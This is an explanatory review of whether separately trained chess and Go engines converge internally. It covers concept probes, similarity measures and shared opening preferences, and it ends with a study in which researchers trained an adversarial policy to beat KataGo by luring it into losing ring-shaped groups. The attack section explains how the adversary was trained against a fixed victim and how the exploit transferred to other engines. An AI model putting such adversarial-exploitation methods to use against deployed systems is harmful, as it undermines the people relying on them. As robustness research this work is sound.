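But a network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues took the activations after each layer of the same Leela network and fed them to the policy output, skipping the remaining layers, to see which move the network would rank first if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first after an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under the same selection criteria. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution ended in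 checkmate.

They then repeated all three look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's value output also rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move its other output selected.

About 87% of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. When they pushed the activations against this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which is good evidence that the preference causes most of the failures.

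AlphaZero and Leela come from separate teams and shared no games, so look-ahead in both networks would be a notable case of conceptual convergence. For now the evidence is stronger for Leela, with three experiments, than for AlphaZero, with twelve suggestive positions. The preference for safety was found in one Leela network and could be an accident of its training. Running the same puzzles through networks from other Leela runs would show whether they lose the same solutions.

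The two networks seem to divide their work between layers in a similar way. In AlphaZero, most human concepts stop becoming easier to read from the network after the tenth block, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that later blocks select the move or compute features outside their list. In Leela, the policy read from intermediate layers improved slowly in the middle of the network, from an Elo rating of 993 after layer 5 to 1,082 after layer 10, then rose to 2,268 at the final output. Sandmann and colleagues calculated these ratings from tournaments between the layers, in which each policy played its top move.

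### Networks that learned from Stockfish or from people

Some strong chess networks learn from another engine instead of by self-play. Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's evaluations, and it plays at grandmaster level without search. If a probe finds king safety or centre control in this network, that is weak evidence of independent discovery, because the network learned from Stockfish, which already contained human ideas. The version of Stockfish used was also a recent one that had been trained partly on Leela's data.

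*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) probes this transformer for six strategic themes, such as control of the centre and knights on protected outposts. It uses positions from a standard test collection and 240 new ones from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. The shuffle makes memorised openings useless but leaves the rules of movement the same. The paper reports that the network plays at about 2,750 Elo in normal chess and falls to nearer amateur level in Chess960.

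The probes were also less accurate when Lomasov and colleagues fitted them on normal chess and tested them on Chess960. In the results table, accuracy fell for all six themes and all three kinds of probe, by 1 to 12 percentage points and just under 8 on average. These drops are smaller than the 10–20% given in the abstract. For knight outposts, the sparse probe's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. The individual figures are imprecise because each theme has only 40 Chess960 positions.

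Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and does not really understand the concepts. The large fall in playing strength supports a version of this. The probe results are weaker evidence, because a probe fitted on one kind of position may have learned quirks of those positions even if the network's own concept carries over to others. Self-play engines might also struggle in Chess960 if they had trained only from the normal starting position, so the weakness may not come from imitating Stockfish.

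The accuracy of the probes also fell with depth, from about 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift towards "alien" representations. A more mundane explanation is that the late layers mainly prepare the output and no longer hold a general description of the position in a form the probes can read. In AlphaZero, probe accuracy mostly levelled off instead of falling, but the two studies used different architectures, concepts and probes, so the contrast can't be attributed to self-play.

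Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of different strengths, is a still weaker test of convergence. It learned from human games, so human concepts inside it are no surprise. It does reveal a problem for anyone who wants to compare networks layer by layer. Maia-3 takes an Elo rating as an input and adjusts its play to match. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off each of its 128 attention heads in turn and recorded how much this changed the score of a given move. From these changes he calculated the average depth of the computation,

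$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the total effect of the heads in layer $\ell$.

The average depth for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, increased by 0.88 layers in an eight-layer network as the rating input rose from 700 to 2,500. It also increased for quiet moves and blunders. The weights stayed the same, so where a computation happens can shift even within one network. Two training runs could therefore produce networks that share a concept but use it at different depths. Probing every block, as McGrath and colleagues did, guards against missing such a concept, while comparing only block 10 with block 10 would not.

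### Concepts that humans did not have

All of these probes start from a concept that people could already define, so they cannot find one that two engines share but no human has thought of. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues search AlphaZero for concepts unknown to humans, which they describe as the part of the machine's knowledge, $M$, that lies outside human knowledge, $H$.

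Their method looks for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separate the lines of play its search prefers from inferior ones. It then discards any direction that adds little to what human games already contain or that another network can't learn from examples. They showed positions illustrating the remaining concepts to four top grandmasters, who got better at solving similar positions after studying AlphaZero's choices. The sample was small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice, but the result suggests that people can learn at least some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar knowledge.

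A second network's ability to learn a concept from chosen examples shows that the concept isn't specific to one set of weights, but it doesn't settle whether another training run would have found the concept unaided. Finding the same unfamiliar concepts in a run with a different seed would be better evidence of convergence than finding the same piece values, because neither the experimenter's choice of concepts nor the most obvious consequences of the rules could explain the match.

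### Measuring similarity without human concepts

A more direct approach is to compare two networks with each other and leave human concepts out of it. Matching them number by number won't work, because the same information can sit in different places after different runs. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed a measure that gets around this, called centred kernel alignment (CKA). To apply it to chess, one would show both networks the same set of positions and record their activations in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per position and the average of each column subtracted. The linear version is

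$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. In effect, CKA asks whether pairs of positions that look alike to one network also look alike to the other. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it doesn't change if one network stores the same information in rotated form.

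Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could match corresponding layers in image networks trained from different random weights, and even in networks with different architectures. Earlier methods had failed to do this, which some researchers took as a sign that separately trained networks had little in common internally. One way to compare networks of different depths is to average the score over all pairs of layers, as *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) does. This method could compare AlphaZero's 20 blocks with Leela's 15 layers.

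A search found no study that compares separately trained chess or Go networks using CKA or a similar measure, though one may exist. The claim that such engines share internal concepts therefore relies on probes for human concepts and a few studies of look-ahead. Researchers could already make this comparison with separately trained networks from the Leela project.

Two networks given the same boards will resemble each other somewhat even before training, so their score would have to be compared with a baseline from untrained networks. In the image networks, the shared part lay mostly in the directions along which activations vary most. Two chess networks could get a high score because both encode material and the stage of the game, and still differ on the finer details that decide a difficult position.

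CKA would be particularly useful for comparing DeepMind's four chess runs, because their preferences in the Ruy Lopez split evenly. If the internal representations of runs with the same preference were no more similar than those of runs with opposite preferences, the choice of opening would probably be a superficial difference between networks that otherwise evaluate chess in much the same way.

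## Go openings in AlphaGo Zero, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and KataGo

No published Go experiment was found that repeated training with only the seed changed, as DeepMind did in its four chess runs. The evidence on Go openings comes from the game records of separate engines, a few measurements during training, and forum posts by KataGo's developer.

### Corner points and the 3-3 invasion

Go games usually begin in the corners, where two edges of the board help enclose territory. Players name a corner point by its distance from those edges. A stone on the 3-3 point, three lines in from both, secures the corner but has little effect elsewhere. A stone on the 4-4 point has more influence over the sides and centre but leaves the corner open to attack. The 3-4 point is a compromise between the two. A joseki is a standard sequence of corner moves that players consider fair to both sides.

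In a 3-3 invasion, a player places a stone on the 3-3 point, underneath an opponent's stone on the 4-4 point. The invader takes the corner, and the defender gets a wall of stones facing outwards. DeepMind explains that players had long thought the textbook sequence unsuitable for the opening because the wall was worth too much. AlphaGo invaded early anyway, but left out some of the textbook moves. This made the corner slightly less secure, gave the defender less influence and kept several follow-up moves available.

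### Joseki in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) counts corner sequences in the 4.9 million self-play games of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, treating rotated and reflected versions of a sequence as the same.

Five joseki from professional play appeared during training, including the small avalanche, the "attach and draw back" and two pincers, in which a player hems in an approaching stone from its far side. All five were rare, partly because they are long, exact sequences, and changing a single move makes a different sequence. In the paper's plots, the most common stayed below 0.4% and the rarest below 0.003%. The paper dates each discovery to the joseki's first appearance in a self-play game. With millions of games and deliberate noise in the search, a sequence can appear once by luck, so the frequencies are better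 evidence of what the engine had learned.

The paper also identifies the most frequent corner sequence at several stages of training. At 10 hours it was a weak corner move, presumably the one labelled "1-1 point", the very corner of the board. At 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion, in a form that professionals also play. AlphaGo Zero later found and preferred a new variation. Silver and colleagues say that it ultimately favoured previously unknown variants, but they don't claim that it had refuted the human joseki. A sequence can fall out of use because an alternative is slightly better, or because the two are equal and the search has settled on one, as in the Ruy Lopez.

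*AlphaGo Zero Patterns*, an article on the Go website 361points, raises the possibility that AlphaGo Zero found a move early and then discarded it. AlphaGo Zero often ignored an approach to its 4-4 stone, which let the opponent approach from the other side as well. Humans traditionally answered by wedging a stone in between, but AlphaGo Zero never did this in the published games. Those games are a tiny sample of the millions it played, so they can't show whether it discarded the move or never found it.

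DeepMind also trained a larger AlphaGo Zero network for 40 days, again from random weights. The paper gives no joseki timeline for that run, so we can't tell from it whether the network adopted and dropped the same sequences in the same order.

### How play changed during ELF OpenGo's training

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes two models trained at Facebook. The team changed the code while training the first, a prototype from April 2018, so it can't be reproduced exactly. The second came from the main training run, which started from random weights and generated about 20 million games.

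The main run matched the prototype after about a million training steps and was winning about 60% of their games by the end. The run's strength fluctuated a lot, even after Tian and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. Opening preferences may fluctuate too, so a single network may not represent the run that produced it.

Silver and colleagues, by contrast, reported smooth progress for AlphaGo Zero. The difference may lie partly in how the teams measured strength. When Tian and colleagues rated each sampled network only against the one before it, their main run also seemed to improve fairly steadily, but a tournament among all the sampled networks showed a decline between steps 300,000 and 400,000. AlphaGo Zero also had a safeguard that ELF OpenGo lacked. A new network could take over self-play only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against the current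 one.

Tian and colleagues expected the main run to learn the endgame first and the opening last. An untrained network gives the search no useful guidance, so the search can only find good moves near the end of the game, where it reaches the actual score. Once the network has learned to evaluate those positions, the search can use its evaluations to find good moves slightly earlier, and so on back to the opening.

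To test this, they compared moves from the main run's self-play games with the prototype's predictions. Agreement on the first 60 moves rose more slowly than agreement on moves 61–120 and 121–180, but the two later stages improved at almost the same rate. They traced the lag in the opening to the start of the run, when the network overfitted to a narrow set of games. They conclude that the backward progression is weak, and suspect that the network quickly learns the easy positions at every stage of the game and then improves on the hard ones.

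Early in the run, the network also overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the training games became less varied. This could have affected the network's openings. ELF OpenGo's training program corrected for the problem by sampling Black's wins and White's wins equally.

### The 3-3 invasion in other engines

Leela Zero networks were already playing 3-3 invasions when Facebook released ELF OpenGo in May 2018. 361points' *Facebook ELF Influence On LeelaZero Opening Patterns* examined about ten networks from just before and shortly after the release. One of their two most common patterns was a 3-3 invasion beneath a 4-4 stone with no other stones nearby. In the other, the opponent approached a 3-4 stone with a knight's move (shaped like a chess knight's move), and the reply was a quiet knight's move along the side. Across this small group of networks, the invasion became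 less popular for a while and then recovered.

These Leela Zero networks were much weaker than ELF OpenGo's, which won between 89% and 94% of the games in three matches against them. Leela Zero had therefore learned to play the invasion long before it reached ELF OpenGo's strength.

Two KataGo runs also often invaded at the 3-3 point in even games. Wu compares the two, one new and one already released, in the forum thread *KataGo new run*. In handicap games, where the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, the released version began by invading all four corners, but the new one did not. The new run's training had included games in which one side searched more than the other, so the stronger side learned to complicate the game and the weaker side learned to keep it simple. Wu suggested that an early invasion might settle the corner too quickly and make the game easier for a weaker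 opponent.

| Engine | Early 3-3 invasion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | The most frequent corner sequence at 47 hours, before a new variation replaced it | Counts from self-play games, by Silver and colleagues |
| Leela Zero, about ten networks from May 2018 | Part of one of the two most common patterns | Pattern counts by 361points |
| KataGo, first version in Wu's comparison | Common in even games, and in all four corners of handicap games | Wu's description |
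| KataGo, newer run in Wu's comparison | Common in even games, but no longer the standard start to handicap games | Wu's description |
| ELF OpenGo | No comparable count found | None |

The table shows that the engines share a preference for a type of move, but not that they invade at the same moment, in the same corner or with the same continuation.

### Differences in rules, komi and style

Komi is the points White receives for moving second. Most engines modelled on AlphaZero trained with one board size and one set of rules. Wu varied the komi, the board size and some of the rules from game to game, and gave KataGo's network these settings as inputs. KataGo's preference for the 3-3 point therefore can't result from training only at a komi of 7.5.

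A fixed komi may still influence other choices. Tian and colleagues had ELF OpenGo play itself with one side searching twice as much. That side won 80–90% of its games as White but only 55–75% as Black, and the benefit of the extra search for Black shrank towards nothing as both sides searched more. They take this as a sign that a 7.5-point komi puts Black at a considerable disadvantage. A network trained only at that komi mostly learns Black's openings from games in which Black starts slightly behind.

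The scoring rules also affect how many moves are equally good. On the 9x9 board, 4-4 is probably the most popular first move among strong engines. According to KataGo's analysis in KataGo Opening Books' *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries*, the only replies to 4-4 that keep the game level under Japanese rules are the diagonally opposite 4-4 point and the 4-5 points. More moves are optimal under area scoring, which counts a player's stones as well as the empty points they surround.

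Arithmetic probably explains much of this difference. Suppose every point on the 9×9 board ends up belonging to one side, with $B$ points for Black and $W$ for White. Since $B + W = 81$, the margin is

$$B - W = 2B - 81$$

which is always odd and so changes in steps of two. Japanese rules count surrounded empty points and captured stones, so the margin can change by one. A small mistake that costs a point under Japanese rules may cost nothing under area scoring. The same reasoning applies to the 361 points of the full board, and engines that train with area scoring may therefore have more ties to settle by chance.

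KataGo's objective also differs. According to Jane Street, it gives some weight to the score as well as to winning, which helps it find strong moves in handicap games. ELF OpenGo and other AlphaZero-style engines do poorly in such games.

In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu also says that some KataGo runs seem randomly a little more aggressive or conservative than others, and that this affects their score estimates. According to KataGo's release notes, older networks predicted the average final score if the engine played on against itself. If Black gets a free stone, worth about 14 points, such a network might predict a 20-point win, because White would take risks to catch up and lose another six points on average. A more cautious run might predict a smaller win from the same position. Later networks also estimate how many points would make the game fair,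 which depends less on a run's style. Anyone comparing the scores of older KataGo networks could mistake a difference in risk-taking for a disagreement about the position.

Players' impressions of style are harder to interpret. In *A new run of KataGo released*, birdinhand wrote that a very small KataGo network fought more than a Leela Zero network of the same depth and played close endgames better. The endgame comment fits KataGo's score training, but it comes from one amateur's experience with two weak networks.

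Another forum discussion shows that such impressions can mislead. Wu had posted KataGo games played under ancient Chinese rules that deduct points for each separate group. One reader thought the last game looked more like the Go of later masters and asked whether it came from a longer training run. Wu, posting as lightvector, replied in *Some more group tax games!* that all the games came from about the same point in one run. He also saw no reason to expect the engine's preferences to develop in the same order as human ones.

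### How to measure agreement

A better comparison would show two engines the same positions and record their first choices. If $m_f(s)$ is engine $f$'s preferred move in position $s$, its agreement with engine $g$ over $n$ positions is

$$A(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[m_f(s_i) = m_g(s_i)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The engines should search the same number of positions per move, under the same rules and komi. Since most of them only know one komi, KataGo would have to be set to 7.5.

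Comparisons of opening moves need to account for symmetry. The four 4-4 points are equivalent on an empty board, so two engines that always open on a 4-4 point but pick the corner at random would match only 25% of the time unless the researcher counted equivalent moves as the same. Move order causes a similar problem, because two engines may occupy the same two corners but start with different ones.

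The match rate between two engines should also be compared with the rate between two networks from the same training run, which will disagree on some positions, especially where several moves are equally good. If networks from the same run matched 70% of the time and networks from different engines matched 65% of the time, separate training would account for only about five percentage points of disagreement. The two networks from the same run should differ in strength by about as much as the two engines do, since differences in strength also affect which moves networks choose. With 1,000 positions and a match rate of 65%, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points, or more if many of the positions come from the same game.

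More search can help show why two engines disagree. It should often correct a misjudged move and bring the engines' choices together, but if the moves are tied, the disagreement may persist with any feasible amount of search. Having each engine evaluate the other's choice would also help, because two engines can pick different moves while rating both almost equally.

We found no published match rate for any pair among AlphaGo Zero, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and KataGo. The closest measurement compares ELF OpenGo's main run with its prototype. Tian and colleagues plot the match rates over time and note that they level off at different values for different stages of the game, which they attribute to players having more reasonable moves early on. They give no baseline from within a single run. If the first 30 moves of the self-play games were drawn at random from the search results, as in AlphaGo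 Zero, that would also lower the match rate in the opening.

Agreement with human players is no substitute. The three-day and 40-day AlphaGo Zero networks predicted 49.0% and 51.3% of the moves in the same collection of professional games. Both must have chosen the professional's move in at least

$$49.0\% + 51.3\% - 100\% = 0.3\%$$

of positions, so these figures guarantee almost no agreement between the networks. They also allow it to be as high as 97.7%, since the networks must differ wherever only one of them matches the professional. ELF OpenGo's match rate with professionals levelled off at about 46% by step 125,000, on a different set of games, while the network continued to get much stronger. Matching human moves is therefore a poor measure of strength as well.

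### Why the engines agree

Shared data can't explain why all of these engines play the early 3-3 invasion. AlphaGo Zero found it in its own games, and Leela Zero was playing the invasion before it could have learned from ELF OpenGo. Shared data could still explain similarities between ELF OpenGo and later Leela Zero networks.

It is unclear how much of the agreement comes from the quality of the moves and how much from the training method. The AlphaGo version in DeepMind's account originally trained on human games, in which experts avoided the early invasion, while AlphaGo Zero started from random play. Both came to favour the invasion, so the preference is less likely to depend on how training began, although both programs combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search.

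Human professionals provide a test outside the engines. DeepMind reported that at least one had already tried AlphaGo's version of the invasion in an official game. Professionals have good reason to drop a move that loses games, so lasting adoption suggests that the move is at least playable. But it isn't another independent discovery, because they learned the move from an engine. Facebook AI Research says that ELF OpenGo supports AlphaZero's finding that many professional moves are suboptimal. That is weaker evidence about any particular opening, because it relies on the engine's own evaluations, and winning a game doesn't show which moves won it.

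Handicap games show that the training method can also produce a shared habit. Ordinary self-play matches two equally strong players, so it does little to teach a network how to set problems for a weaker opponent. After Wu trained KataGo on unequal games, it stopped invading all four corners at the start, and Wu describes its new handicap style as very different from that of every other engine trained purely by self-play. The four-corner invasions were probably a by-product of equal self-play rather than the best way to give a handicap.

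The most plausible explanation for the engines' broad preference for early 3-3 invasions in even games is that the move is good, since it appeared under different komi, training data and starting points. The evidence is much weaker for the exact variation or for how often an engine should play it. A direct test of the move's quality would have one engine play many games against itself, with one side banned from early 3-3 invasions in half of them. Go games at a komi of 7.5 can't end in a draw, so detecting a one-percentage-point difference in that side's win rate, at two standard errors, would take about 20,000 games with the ban and 20,000 without it.

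An easier check would be to count the same corner sequences in ELF OpenGo's public archive of 20 million self-play games. Tracking the counts throughout the training run would show whether the 3-3 invasion became the most common sequence, as it did in AlphaGo Zero, and whether the same new variation replaced it.

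## The cyclic-group weakness shared by Go engines

Many strong Go engines misjudge cyclic groups, which are connected groups of stones that form a large ring around other stones. The engines rate these groups as almost perfectly safe even when the opponent is about to capture them. Several engines may play the early 3-3 invasion because it is a good move, but that kind of explanation doesn't work for a shared mistake.

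### Training an adversary against KataGo

For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose is to beat one fixed engine, called the victim. The victim was the strongest network from KataGo's public training run that had a reliable rating at the time. The adversary could see the network's output for any position but had no access to its weights.

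The adversary started from random weights and trained much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against KataGo and learned only from its own turns. Its search also had to predict KataGo's moves. In the search tree, it chose moves by the usual score on its own turns and drew them from KataGo's policy on KataGo's turns. This prediction takes little computation but is imperfect, because it treats KataGo as if it moved without looking ahead.

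A randomly initialized adversary has no chance against full-strength KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained theirs against a small, early KataGo network that used no search. Once the adversary was winning more than half its games (later three-quarters), they switched to a stronger KataGo network or gave KataGo more search, up to 131,072 visits per move. An earlier adversary had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, so they patched that fault before training this one.

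The finished adversary made 600 visits per move. Its results against the unpatched network were:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human at about 128 visits. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer. The last figure comes from fifty games, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 58% to 84%.

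Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo's network, mostly for games against versions of KataGo that searched heavily. A version of the adversary trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute won 94% of its games against the patched network at 4,096 visits. An attacker therefore needs far less compute than KataGo's developers did, but finding the attack still took a lot of it.

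The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. In more than 2,300 public games on the KGS server, it reached only about 17 kyu, also a novice rank. Its search treated these opponents as KataGo, which may have made it lose some games, but Wang and colleagues doubt that modeling them better would have helped much. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent a cycle like this because they place all players on a single scale.

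### How KataGo loses a ring

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary started a small square group that looked dead by normal standards, and KataGo built stones around it. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded those stones, and they closed into a ring. Until the adversary's move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move that someone with a few months' experience might have found, but it played elsewhere and lost the whole group.

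KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of such a game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post about the attack, while a human surrounds its group the engine often makes small, slack moves elsewhere, like those AlphaGo made when it was far ahead.

The adversary tends to win or lose by a large margin because it gives up most of the board to set the trap. The project's page *Cyclic attack* lists ten sample games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

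More search should help, because a deep enough look-ahead reaches the capture. To test this, a Go expert on the team picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, each KataGo's last chance to win. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but it found a winning move in eight with 500,000.

The fully trained adversary set deeper traps, however. When it beat KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 6.4 in the earlier adversary's wins at low search. In five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion. The search relies on the network's value estimates at the positions where it stops, so it is unlikely to detect the threat if those estimates are wrong at every point before the capture.

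### The same error in other engines

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their attack worked on other engines without further training (zero-shot transfer). Their adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. The 95% intervals are about 3% to 12% and 1.5% to 8%, so these games don't show that either engine is more vulnerable.

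These rates are low, but a 17-kyu player would normally lose every game. In an online discussion of the attack, Tony Wang calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-rated human would rank in about the top 250. He also said that the adversary beat both engines by capturing rings. The project's page *Transfer* lists two of the wins against Leela Zero, with margins of 354.5 and 367.5 points. Leela Zero could not resign in these games, and at a komi of 6.5, those margins mean that the adversary finished with all 361 points on the board.

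Humans have used the attack against other engines more successfully than the adversary did. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. According to the project's *Human games* page, he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, which ran a customised KataGo. He lost the other game despite capturing the ring, because the bot had enough points elsewhere. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a top professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, SAI and Fine Art.

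Wu gave Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Minigo positions that already contained a ring, and found that their policies and values were all badly wrong. In a post quoted in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he says he had seen the same problem in ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero a couple of years before the attack. These tests are the most direct evidence of a common flaw because they don't depend on anyone's skill at steering a game towards a ring. But Wu did them by hand and doesn't say how many positions he tried.

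The evidence that Golaxy is vulnerable is weaker. A video shows Golaxy and Fine Art misjudging prepared positions in the same way as KataGo, but this doesn't prove that an opponent could force such a position in a real game. Other players have since done so against Fine Art and won. The project's page *Vision transformer* lists Golaxy among the engines vulnerable to the attack, but a search found no published win against Golaxy.

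| Engine | Wins with the ring attack | Errors on prepared ring positions |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | The adversary, Pelrine and others | Yes |
| Leela Zero | The adversary (6.1%), Pelrine (six of nine at 4,096 visits) and others | Yes, in Wu's tests |
| ELF OpenGo | The adversary (3.5%) and human players | Yes, in Wu's tests |
| Minigo | None found | Yes, in Wu's tests |
| Fine Art | Human players | Yes, in a video |
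| SAI | Human players | No test found |
| Golaxy | None found | Yes, in a video |

Of these seven engines, only KataGo, ELF OpenGo and Minigo can be treated as independent of one another, since they have separate code and trained on separate games. Leela Zero and SAI have links to ELF OpenGo, and too little is public about Fine Art and Golaxy. If three out of three independent training runs produce a flaw, then at least 37% of such runs would develop it, at 95% confidence. The sample is small, but it makes the flaw unlikely to be an accident of KataGo's training. The three engines also can't have learned it from each other's games, though they all follow AlphaZero's general design.

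### Why the trained attack transfers poorly

One participant in the online discussion first took the low transfer rates to mean that the flaw was KataGo's alone, but withdrew the claim after seeing the other evidence. The attack has two stages, and the win rate combines them:

$$P(\text{win}) \approx P(\text{surrounded ring}) \times P(\text{engine fails to save it} \mid \text{surrounded ring})$$

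If Leela Zero never defended a surrounded ring but ended up with one in only 6% of its games, the adversary would win about 6% of the games. Wu's test positions isolate how well an engine defends a ring from how often it ends up with one.

The adversary's training probably made the first factor very high against KataGo and much lower against other engines. Its search assumed that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo would move as KataGo does, so it repeatedly mispredicted their replies. The attack can also easily fail by accident. The team's expert examined ten games that the adversary had lost to KataGo. In six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, often with moves that also made sense as routine play by the side that was ahead. In the other four, the adversary could have captured the ring but failed to. An engine with different habits could escape more often without recognising the danger.

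The attack doesn't even transfer reliably within KataGo's own training run. The adversary trained against the late network also did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through training, but poorly against a very early one. At one stage the adversary won less against the early network, but the expert doubted that this network evaluated the threatened groups better. The early network seemed to make more defensive moves when ahead, some of which happened to save a group.

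Pelrine's results also suggest that the strategy transfers better than the trained adversary. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero, and the 95% interval for his win rate is about 30% to 93%, well above the adversary's range against that engine. Leela Zero searched less in those nine games, but Pelrine also beat it at 100,000 visits. Wu accepts that differences in style could make rings easier or harder to set up, but he attributes most of the gap to the lack of training against the other engines. He expects an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo to beat them consistently.

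### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu has proposed a mechanism that could produce this error in any engine with a convolutional network. Information about a distant liberty moves through such a network from stone to stone, about one step per layer. Wu suspects that the network learns to pass running totals of liberties along a group in both directions. For example, a stone that receives a count of 3 from the east and has one liberty of its own would pass 4 to the west.

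Number the stones in order along the group, and let $\ell_j$ be the number of liberties that stone $j$ contributes. After $t$ steps, the total at stone $i$ is

$$T_i(t) = \ell_i + \sum_{k=1}^{t} \ell_{i-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{t} \ell_{i+k}$$

with one sum arriving from each direction. In a chain, nothing lies beyond the two ends, so each liberty counts once and the total stops at the right number. Branches cause no trouble either, as long as they never join up again. In a ring, the numbering wraps around and the same liberties come past again and again.

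In this example, a ring of 12 stones, such as the outline of a four-by-four square, has four liberties, next to stones 2, 4, 8 and 10. The total is read at stone 0, which has no liberties next to it. For comparison, the last column shows the total when an opposing stone replaces stone 6, turning the ring into a chain.

| Steps | Total in the ring | Total in the broken ring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
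| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 24 | 16 | 4 |

Each 12-step lap adds 4 to the count from each direction. KataGo's network had 40 blocks of layers, enough for three laps and a total of 24. A real network is unlikely to add this neatly, since each layer learns its own weights. But if the opponent needs four moves to capture the ring and the network's count is 16, the network will give a low value to defending it.

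Wu's forum post applies the same idea to eyes. Counting an eye twice would be a worse error than counting liberties twice, because two eyes make a group permanently safe, while extra liberties only help it in a race. The eye version may also explain KataGo's behavior better. KataGo's input includes low liberty counts, so the network shouldn't need to calculate them when a ring is nearly captured. Yet its estimate often stays high until just before the capture, which would make sense if it had counted two eyes for the ring.

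A correct algorithm would have to track which parts of the ring it had already counted, and training does little to reward learning one. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common, and a few layers can recognise them by shape. Wu estimates that large rings that are not otherwise safe probably occur in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years. If 0.1% of training positions contained such a ring and the network were completely wrong about the result in all of them, the average squared error of its value estimates would rise by only 0.004, on a scale where the largest possible error is 4. Even a wrong count often leads to the right verdict, because some large rings survive anyway.

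### Evidence for and against the mechanism

Wu compared positions where a group forms a complete ring with edited versions where the ring has a gap. He kept the other tactical features as similar as he could, and the group inside the ring remained surrounded. KataGo consistently misjudged the complete rings but judged the broken ones correctly. This held whether the ring's liberties lay mostly outside it or between the ring and the inner group.

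*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* doubts that miscounting fully explains the weakness, because KataGo solves simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that KataGo solves those problems when no large ring is present, which suggests that the ring itself causes the failure.

Wang and colleagues examined the network's activations on pairs of similar positions. The positions in each pair differed by one or two stones, which closed or opened a ring but did not change the best move or the safety of any group. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. The clearest difference in activations appeared at layer 26, where two of the 256 channels (each a 19-by-19 grid of numbers) changed across the entire board. The same channels stood out in three different pairs, though less strongly in one where the ring was safe. They showed nothing unusual in a control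 pair where the ring was broken in both positions.

KataGo networks later trained on ring positions also differed from the original at these two channels. But the two kinds of network start to diverge clearly around layer 21, so the cause may lie before layer 26. A change across the entire board also looks more like the result of a misjudgement than like a running total being passed around a ring.

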